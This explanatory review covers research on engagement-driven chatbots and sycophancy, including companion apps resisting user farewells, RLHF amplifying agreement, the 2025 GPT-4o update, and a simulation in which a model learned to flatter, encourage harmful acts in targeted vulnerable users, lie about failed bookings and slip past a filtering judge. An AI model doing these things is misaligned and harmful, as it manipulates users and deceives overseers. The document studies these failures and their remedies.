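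The two TikTok figures imply a high cost of being left out. If a world without TikTok counts as zero, the average user is at −$24 with the app. Quitting while everyone else stays would be $55 worse, so a student who was the only one without it would be at −$79. Using TikTok is then the better of two bad options, even for someone with perfect self-control. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that fear of missing out was the most common reason students gave for using an app they wished did not exist. Students still placed a large positive value on map apps when asked the same questions, so they were not just expressing a dislike of technology. But only about half of the people who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and they may have been unusually ready to leave.

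This kind of trap is probably weaker for chatbots, because most people use them alone. It could still affect a student who would prefer that nobody used chatbots for coursework but doesn't want to be the only student without one.

### Engagement and stated preferences

Experiments in which people leave a platform measure the effect of the whole platform, but the effect of pursuing engagement may differ from one kind of content to another. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, looked at individual tweets. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten types of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets this system would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the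 user followed. The users then saw both sets mixed together and said for each tweet whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Overall, users rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher than the most-recent set, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the engagement-ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the most-recent set. The political tweets that the ranking picked were also much angrier. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with engagement ranking than without it. A company that looked only at time spent, or even at average satisfaction, would have missed that its ranking made political content worse by its users' standards.

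Ranking by what users say they want would have drawbacks too. When Milli and colleagues rebuilt each timeline from the tweets the user said they most wanted to see, it contained less anger but also fewer tweets from the other political side. The rebuilt timelines showed less hostility towards the user's own side, but about as much towards the other side. Stated preferences are also momentary ratings, so the study compared engagement with another imperfect measure rather than with how users' lives went.

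### Engagement as a chatbot's reward

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with AI characters, trained a reward model on engagement. In the simplest version, a response counted as good if the user sent another message after it and bad if the conversation ended there. The reward model learned to predict this from millions of past responses. Whenever a user wrote something, the chatbot generated several responses and the app displayed the one the reward model scored highest. The researchers changed only which responses users saw and did not retrain the chatbot.

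In live tests, conversations became up to 70% longer, and user retention rose by more than 30%. With the smallest reward model built on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the gain in conversation length kept growing as training data increased and reached about 50% at 24 million examples.

Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and come back more often. But a label that records only whether the user replied doesn't distinguish someone enjoying a story from someone who meant to be asleep an hour ago. Both send another message, which trains the reward model to treat the last response as good.

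The rise in retention looks more encouraging, but only if impulse plays no part in opening the app. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective self makes that decision, so an app that gave people nothing of value would lose them. In the digital addiction study, however, Allcott and colleagues found that over 70% of participants often or always checked their phones as soon as they woke up. If people can come to want a chatbot more while liking it less, some return visits will reflect the same kind of habit.

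Chai's experiments used a small model by 2026 standards. Outsiders can't see whether companies now set targets for time spent or return visits, or how much weight those targets carry. A company can also favour engagement without training on it, by using data on usage to help choose which model to release. The financial incentive is easier to see. Many companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, make money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so they generally earn more when people stay longer.

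### After the user says goodbye

When a user says goodbye to a chatbot, the developer can tell roughly when the user, on reflection, wanted to stop, which session length doesn't show. Whatever keeps the conversation going after that is likely to be unwanted. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations across three collections of chatbot logs, and farewells were more common in longer conversations.

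The researchers then checked how six companion apps responded to a goodbye. They ran 200 short conversations with each app, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the user's side, and ended each conversation with a farewell. Two of the researchers judged whether the app's response was emotionally manipulative. In some responses, the chatbot told the user it was too soon to go. In others, it hinted at something the user would miss or implied that leaving would hurt it. In a few, the character grabbed the user by the arm.

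PolyBuzz tried to stop people from leaving 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.ai 26.5% and Chai 13.5%, for a total of 374 of 1,000 responses. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did so. The audit can't show the cause, which could be training, the company's instructions or the character descriptions that users write. Chai's rate was the lowest of the five, so a company's interest in longer conversations doesn't by itself predict how often its app will try to stop people from leaving.

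De Freitas and colleagues tested manipulative replies to a goodbye on 1,161 American adults, who each chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said they were leaving. When the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing, people stayed another 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages on average, compared with 16 seconds and 0.2 messages after a plain farewell. The other four manipulative replies also kept people longer than the plain farewell. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in three-quarters of them the user had said again that they were leaving.

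Expected enjoyment does not explain why people stayed. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, those who had chatted for 15 minutes rated their expected enjoyment of continuing at about 57 out of 100, whichever farewell they received. A farewell that promised one more thing raised their curiosity from 52 to 68. This resembles a rise in p in the model, because the message lengthened the conversation without increasing how much people expected to enjoy it.

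In a final experiment, participants read one of the farewells and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral message, 70 when the chatbot begged the user to stay, and 74 when it grabbed them, but only 43 when it promised one more thing. That promise had also kept people longest, so a company would be unlikely to notice the problem by tracking cancellations. All of these effects lasted only minutes, among paid participants who had never used the chatbot before, so they don't show how the same messages would affect someone who had used a companion for months.

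### When a short session is a good one

Feeds are a poor guide to chatbots when the user has a task to finish. In the feed model, longer sessions mean more benefit to the user if no impulse is involved. But someone who needs a single answer gets nearly all the benefit when it arrives, and every message before that reduces their net gain. If the answer is worth 10 and each message subtracts 1, the user gains 8 from a two-message conversation and 4 from a six-message one. A chatbot trained to prolong conversations would serve this user worse even if it didn't appeal to impulse at all.

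A developer can't tell whether a long session is good or bad without knowing what the user came for. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) gives the example of an engineer who wants a quick answer and a student who learns more from a long conversation. It also describes a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating their feelings while delaying real progress. The user who wants to open a bakery might get far more from an hour spent on rent and savings than from five minutes spent on names for the shop, but they might also spend that hour going over the same points again.

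Chatbots also give developers finer control than feeds do. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a feed to a party host who can bioengineer chips to make guests eat as many as possible. But a feed can only select from posts that other people have made, whereas a chatbot can write a new response for each user at every turn.

Users also have some control, and Shirali models how much. Suppose a chatbot built to maximise engagement can respond to a certain user in an affirming style, which keeps them talking for 30 minutes, or a challenging style, which keeps them talking for 10 but does them more good. The affirming style produces more engagement unless the user refuses it more than two-thirds of the time. With each refusal, the user gives up whatever smaller benefit that conversation would have brought, so refusing is worthwhile only for people who look far enough ahead. Changing the chatbot's behaviour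 is even harder when other users do benefit from the affirming style, because the chatbot has to work out which kind of user it is dealing with.

Shirali finds that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, greatly reduces how far ahead the user has to look. Chatbot users can already type that they want a shorter or blunter answer. Whether this changes how the chatbot responds to them later depends on whether the developer's objective counts the request or only the length of the conversation.

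## Why do raters' judgments teach models to agree?

Raters compare two responses deliberately, unlike people who keep scrolling on impulse, but deliberate judgments can also favour the wrong response. The best-studied example is sycophancy. By 2021, researchers had suggested that models trained for human approval would learn to seek it in unwanted ways. In 2023, a team based mostly at Anthropic looked for evidence of this in then-current chatbots and ratings.

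### Evidence from early assistants

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The chatbots commented more favourably on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution if the user said they liked it or had written it. If the user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the chatbots often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the chatbots discussed it as that poet's work, even though they could identify the real author when asked.

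Developers had trained all five models on human feedback, so the researchers examined 15,000 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowd-workers had picked the more helpful response. GPT-4 labelled how the responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices when the others were equal. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the strongest predictors. But raters also favoured truthful responses, and no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

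Sharma and colleagues then compared responses that agreed with a user's misconception with responses that corrected it, using 266 common misconceptions. To get the most convincing sycophantic response they could for each one, they generated 4,096 responses that agreed with the user and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Claude 2's reward model, which Anthropic had trained partly on human ratings, scored this response above a brief correction 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but for the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time.

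Crowd-workers usually preferred the explained corrections too, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging responses to someone else's question and could not look anything up, so their errors probably came more from not knowing the answer than from wanting to hear agreement. If so, hiring annotators with no stake in the conversation would not be enough to stop ratings from rewarding sycophancy.

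### How training enlarges a slight preference

A shift of 6 percentage points in raters' choices may look too small to matter. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how training can turn it into a strong habit. They start from the formula for the best possible model under the KL penalty. For a prompt in which the user expresses a false belief, let A be 1 if a response agrees with the belief and 0 if it corrects it. When β is large, so that training changes the model only a little,

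change in the rate of agreement ≈ Cov(A, r) / β

The covariance, Cov(A, r), measures how much agreement and reward vary together among the starting model's responses. It equals p(1 − p) times the reward gap, where p is the starting rate of agreement and the reward gap is the average reward for agreeing responses minus the average for correcting ones.

Suppose raters prefer the agreeing response 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If the starting model agrees half the time, the covariance between agreement and reward is 0.25 × 0.20, or 0.05. With β at 1, agreement rises by about 5 points to 55%, the same as the raters' preference. With β at 0.1, the change is too large for the approximation, so the exact formula is needed. It multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4, and the model agrees 88% of the time.

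| Starting rate of agreement | After training, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 10% | 12% | 14% | 45% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 7% |

As the table shows, how much a model learns to agree depends on the starting model as well as the raters. If the starting model almost never agrees with a false belief, training has little agreement to amplify.

Under strong training, the average reward no longer reliably predicts whether the model will learn to agree, because a few very high-scoring responses can dominate. Suppose half of the starting model's responses correct the user, and each scores 1. The other half agree with the user. Nine in ten of these score 0, but one in ten is unusually persuasive and scores 3. Agreeing responses average only 0.3, and with β at 2, agreement falls from 50% to 45%. Under stronger training, with β at 0.5, agreement rises to 85%,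 nearly all of it from the persuasive responses.

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to the raters. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes raters' choices correctly and there is unlimited data, the gap equals the average log-odds of choosing an agreeing response over a correcting one. Raters can therefore lean towards agreement in most pairs without producing a reward that favours it, because a few firm rejections of terrible advice can outweigh many mild preferences for warmth. For example, if they prefer agreement 55 to 45 in nine pairs out of ten but reject it 95 to 5 in the tenth, the gap is about −0.11.

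Raters might prefer agreement because it feels more supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, since that person is especially likely to hold the misconception.

The researchers tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement, using factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with the reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

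This may help explain why Sharma and colleagues had found mixed effects. When they used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses, two kinds of sycophancy became less common. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to give flattering feedback on work the user liked and to repeat the user's errors about poems.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that leaves the rest of the reward alone. On prompts with a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing response:

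λ = β × log(m₁/m₀)

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting ones. If the formula gives a negative number, the penalty is zero. In the 55% example, λ is 0.20, which cancels the reward gap and keeps agreement at 50%. The researchers prove that among models that agree no more often than the starting model, the one trained with this penalty is closest in KL divergence to the model ordinary training would have produced.

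The correction depends on knowing which users are wrong and which responses agree with them. A developer can check a belief about the capital of France, but nobody can yet know whether a user's hope that their bakery will succeed will prove correct. Agreement is also hard to detect, because a response can endorse a plan by leaving out the risks. Training against an unreliable detector would reward responses that agree in ways it misses. Even with a perfect detector, the correction would not remove sycophancy already present in the starting model. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy.

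### Advice about other people

Many requests for advice contain no factual claim to check. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often chatbots endorse what users have done or plan to do. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek-V3 and a version of GPT-4o from before the update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 for excessive flattery.

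The prompts came from three sources. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the researchers compared the models' answers with human ones, mainly popular Reddit comments. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average. On 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

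The paper's best-known finding is that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The 49% is a difference in percentage points, not a ratio. On the advice questions, the human answers endorsed the user 39% of the time, and the models averaged 48 points more, or about 87%. A relative increase of 48% would put the models at only 58%, 19 points above the human answers. Yet even the least sycophantic model was 38 points above them, according to the description of the published chart in The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. For the Reddit posts, no ratio exists because the researchers chose posts in a way that made the human rate zero. Stanford University (2026) attributes the 49% to both sets of prompts together, and it is close to the average of the two gaps, 48 and 51 points.

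The 87% also excludes every response that took no clear side, which left only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions for a typical model. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tried other ways of counting in their 2025 preprint of the same title, and almost all the models still endorsed users more often than people did. But endorsing a sensible plan isn't sycophantic, so the gap between models and people on general advice is an imperfect measure of unwarranted agreement.

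Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

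| Experiment | Participants | Change in belief of being right | Change in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The changes are differences between people who received sycophantic replies and people who received critical ones. Tone and labelling did not clearly affect either outcome. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

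Yet participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, reported 6% to 9% more trust in the sycophantic AI, and were 13% more willing to use it again. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would reward the sycophantic replies, which made people less willing to apologise.

The experiments had no neutral comparison. In the live chat, the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic rather than flattery making them less so. The ratings also show that people preferred support to disapproval, but most raters face a less stark choice.

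Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), describes a 2026 experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 participants each discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One validated their views, one challenged them, and one was a popular model with no special instructions. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The popular model's effects resembled those of the validating chatbot.

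Hall and Hart measured whether people felt they had learned something, without testing whether they had. Still, the results suggest that raters can notice a benefit that their overall preference doesn't reflect. A developer who asked raters which conversation had taught them more would probably have rewarded the challenging chatbot.

Neither experiment measured wellbeing. Cheng and colleagues asked about intentions right after a conversation and did not check whether anyone later apologised or whether it helped. Some participants in the live chat may have been right about their conflict, and some relationships are not worth repairing. Being less willing to make amends would harm someone who had hurt a good friend, but it might protect someone whose friend kept taking advantage of them.

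Some validation also helps. Li and Shih (2026), in *Managing Anger*, asked 1,208 people to recall something at work that had made them angry and then discuss it with what they believed was a person or an AI. Their partner helped them see the event differently, with or without first acknowledging their feelings. People whose chatbot acknowledged their feelings reported less anger afterwards, according to UCLA Anderson Review. But acknowledging that someone is angry doesn't require telling them they were right. A reward model trained only on which of two responses raters preferred may not learn that distinction, since raters could like a response for its sympathy, its endorsement or both.

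### How much comes from raters?

Raters could have good reason to favour agreement, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore took into account whether each user's claim deserved agreement. It used an AI grader to examine three sets of human comparisons: Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from users of a public website; HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used; and Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries.

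In HH-RLHF, the chosen response was more agreeable than the alternative in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter from ratings because people generally prefer agreement.

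But a small margin can matter after amplification. Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, above the 55% in the worked example. Even Community Alignment's 52% would raise agreement from 50% to about 73% with β at 0.1. These calculations assume that the reward model learns the overall preference and applies it to every prompt. A better reward model might learn to reward agreement only when the user is right.

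The margins for mistaken users matter more, and they differ across the datasets. On moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, the more agreeable response had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but a disadvantage of 2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, so its large margin fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people reward agreement more when they wrote the prompt. But the datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of who does the rating.

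Sycophancy has other sources too. Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, so it must have come partly from the initial training text or the example answers. Human ratings may still have contributed by failing to remove it.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge can create the same problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded responses that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. They trained a small Llama model against rubrics for 20 values and compared each resulting model with one trained to favour the opposite value.

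After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately more often under the original rubric than under its opposite for all 20 values, averaging 39.9% and 36.9% respectively, compared with 37.9% for a neutral judge. The effect is modest, especially since the researchers deliberately picked values likely to encourage sycophancy. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback from rules or AI could avoid annotators' biases, but that depends on how the developer words the rules.

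A chatbot can also become more sycophantic after training when it is given information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user before the user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement. The user's profile was the immediate cause of the increase, but the models may have learned from earlier ratings to tailor their views to the user.

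### Rates in recent models

The same study provides some of the most recent measurements of how often models agree when they shouldn't. Its test contains 3,298 messages designed to draw out unwarranted agreement, on subjects ranging from facts to the user's opinion of themselves. The 14 models tested included Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as well as older models such as GPT-4o. With no profile or earlier conversation, they failed to challenge claims that should have been challenged between 0.18% and 47.88% of the time, and some of the Claude models had rates near zero. Companies had already released newer models by the time the paper appeared in October 2026.

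The near-zero rates suggest that developers can largely prevent sycophancy on single messages of this kind, even if training includes human ratings. The study doesn't show which steps achieved this. Some of the improvement may not require new training. De la Rosa and Madisetti tested eight models in 1,280 simulated conversations with delusional users, and Lee reports that an instruction not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user reduced responses affirming the delusions by 73.8%.

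Averaged across the 14 models in the Meta study, the rate of inappropriate agreement was also much lower when the user seemed open to disagreement (14.0%) than when they did not (34.2%). A would-be baker who asks what could go wrong is therefore more likely to hear about the risks than one who says the decision is final.

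## What happens when users' own approval becomes the reward?

Users also rate chatbots, with a thumbs-up or a heart, and some developers have trained models directly on those clicks. These raters have a stake in the answers they rate.

Unlike annotators, who rate whatever the developer assigns them, users rate only when they feel like it. Users of Meta's AI chatbot leave a heart on about one message in a thousand, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The hearts cluster in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often leave one as they finish a conversation. A model trained on hearts therefore learns mostly from the users who leave them and the moments when they do.

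User feedback also gives a model more to exploit than annotator feedback does. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. When users do the rating, their messages and the chatbot's memory of earlier ones reveal a good deal about them, so training can teach the model which users reward which behavior.

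### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of this kind of training going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, encouraged impulsive actions and fuelled their anger. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

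OpenAI's first post about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A longer post on 2 May explained that the update had combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

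Adding a reward based on users' clicks can make a model more flattering even if the existing reward stays the same. OpenAI has not published how it weights its rewards, but suppose the primary reward scores a frank response 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while the click reward scores the flattering one 1 higher. If clicks make up 10% of the total, the frank response leads by 0.08. At 20%, the flattering response leads by 0.04. If the model initially flatters half the time and β is 0.1, training with the first mixture lowers that to 31%, while training with the second raises it to 60%.

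The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests the company used for release decisions measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test, a live comparison of two versions, seemed to like it. Some of the experts who try out new models by hand reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the users' approval and launched the update.

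Users' approval was therefore part of the reward and then helped decide whether to release the model. The A/B test could confirm that people liked the new model, which is roughly what the added reward had trained it for, but it couldn't show whether they were better off. The testers' doubts were the only evidence against releasing it.

It is still unclear how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. OpenAI described its assessment as early and reported no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

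Afterwards, OpenAI said it would block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned trials with volunteers before some releases. In its first post, OpenAI had also promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when using feedback, but the list of changes in its second post did not include this.

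OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it cared more about whether people had done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It also counted daily, weekly and monthly return visits as a sign of usefulness, although some of these may come from habit. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-4o kept a devoted following and that some users protested its planned retirement in February 2026.

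### Simulated users who reward harm

The GPT-4o update changed the model's behaviour so noticeably that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Manipulation aimed at only a few users would be harder to spot. Williams and colleagues had produced this kind of manipulation in a simulation five months before the update.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. Other language models simulated the users and rated its responses from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on them with a method related to DPO that doesn't need paired responses, and repeated the process with new conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four scenarios.

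| Scenario | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling or taking drugs | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that always fails | Not hearing about the failure | Claim the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something risky for the first time | The chat after they had tried it, because the simulation made it enjoyable | Leave out the risks |
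| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even the most extreme views |

Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging their gambling, so the researchers divided the therapy users into "gameable" users, who gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, and others who did not. Each user's profile hinted at their group, for example by describing them as easily convinced or as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

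A large majority of sensible users offers little protection because the model can behave differently with each group. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and encouraging a user's gambling raises the rating by 2 points if the user is gameable and lowers it by 2 otherwise. Encouraging everyone would lower the average rating by 1.92 points, so training would discourage it if the model couldn't tell the groups apart. But a model that can tell them apart can encourage only the gameable users, gaining 2 points with each and losing nothing with the rest. The size of the minority then mainly affects how many examples the model has to learn from.

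The clue could be unrelated to vulnerability. In one follow-up, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to target people who liked red. In another, both groups started with identical messages, so the model had to infer from the conversation which users were gameable. It made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

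Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. With 2% of users gameable, the model's scores on two sycophancy benchmarks and one for toxic language were no different from those before training. The researchers also had a model trained with 10% gameable users write out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user's wellbeing, which could have reassured a developer who checked only for stated concern for users.

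Larger models, up to Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, also became more harmful. The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward the same things. Williams and colleagues argue that even a small minority of such users would be enough to cause the problem. The 2% result supports this, provided the developer trains on those users' ratings without filtering them effectively.

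### Safety data and a veto

The researchers tried two remedies. One was to mix in safety data from existing collections of human judgments about helpful and harmless responses. Even when this made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. It did improve scores on the sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks, so the model looked safer while it continued to encourage vulnerable users.

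The other remedy was to let an outside judge overrule the users. A summary of the work, *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User Feedback*, describes this as using outside annotators' feedback to "veto" users' feedback. In the experiments, however, the judge was a language model, GPT-4o-mini. Before training, it removed conversations it considered harmful. Williams and colleagues tried asking it a simple question about harm, giving it a list of principles, having it grade harm on a five-point scale, and using the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. The veto often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every scenario.

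Using a judge to filter the training conversations failed in two ways. In the booking scenario, the judge removed conversations in which the model lied about a booking, and the model learned instead to discourage people from travelling, which the judge tended to miss. In the therapy and political scenarios, the judge caught much of the harmful behaviour, but the model still learned it from borderline conversations the judge let through. If slightly worse advice consistently earns slightly higher ratings, training can push a model towards much worse advice than any in its training data.

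For those two scenarios, using the same judge to block responses before users saw them might have worked better than using it only to clean the training data. Human annotators might also have noticed the discouragement that GPT-4o-mini missed, but they would have read the conversation without knowing whether a warning about bad weather in New York was honest advice or a way to hide a failed booking.

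### Hearts from real users

Meta has since trained on approval from real users and measured the results in live tests. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a message would receive a heart, which the Meta AI app calls a Love reaction. They then trained three versions of a chatbot based on Llama 3, which differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted hearts. All three had the same safety reward and the same helpfulness reward, which was based on annotators' judgments.

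| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase in hearts amounts to only about 28 more per 100,000 messages. The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The safety score fell somewhat in both versions trained on hearts.

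The trained chatbots said "bye" more often because messages containing the word were twice as likely as average to receive a heart in the training data, since people often react as a conversation ends. The chatbots also asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one conversation with the version that gave hearts the most weight, a user typed gibberish several times and the chatbot wished them a good day each time. Companion apps that pressure people to stay have the opposite fault, but both behaviors can increase a response that the developer measures.

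The reward model predicted approval very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who left more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. That links hearts to engagement, but doesn't show that users who left them benefited.

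Another Meta team relied less on users' clicks. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found users' signals noisy even after heavy filtering, so it based the main reward on annotators' comparisons. It also predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or keep chatting, but used those predictions only to help select training examples.

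Annotators' judgments did not prevent overoptimisation either. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored the twelfth version higher in more than 70% of comparisons, but engagement fell when Meta tested that version on users. It also used far more emojis, and the team changed its annotation guidelines and training data to reduce them. The team's goal was engagement, so its live tests would not have detected a model that people used more but benefited from less.

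### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, the 2026 study of Claude conversations, examined transcripts for what users came to believe or do, which none of these live tests looked at. Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. They chose these conditions because each can lead people to act in ways they later regret.

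Any of the three could happen to someone who wants to open a bakery. They might wrongly believe that new bakeries rarely fail. They might adopt the chatbot's view that risking the family's savings is brave, although by their own values it would be selfish. Or they might send a resignation letter written by the chatbot that damages relationships they wanted to keep. Losing a skill or choosing to follow someone's advice doesn't count unless it leads to one of these outcomes. The definition is also narrower than wellbeing, since someone can see their situation clearly, act on their own values and still have a miserable year.

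A transcript seldom shows what a person values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, or whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. They used Claude models to rate each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

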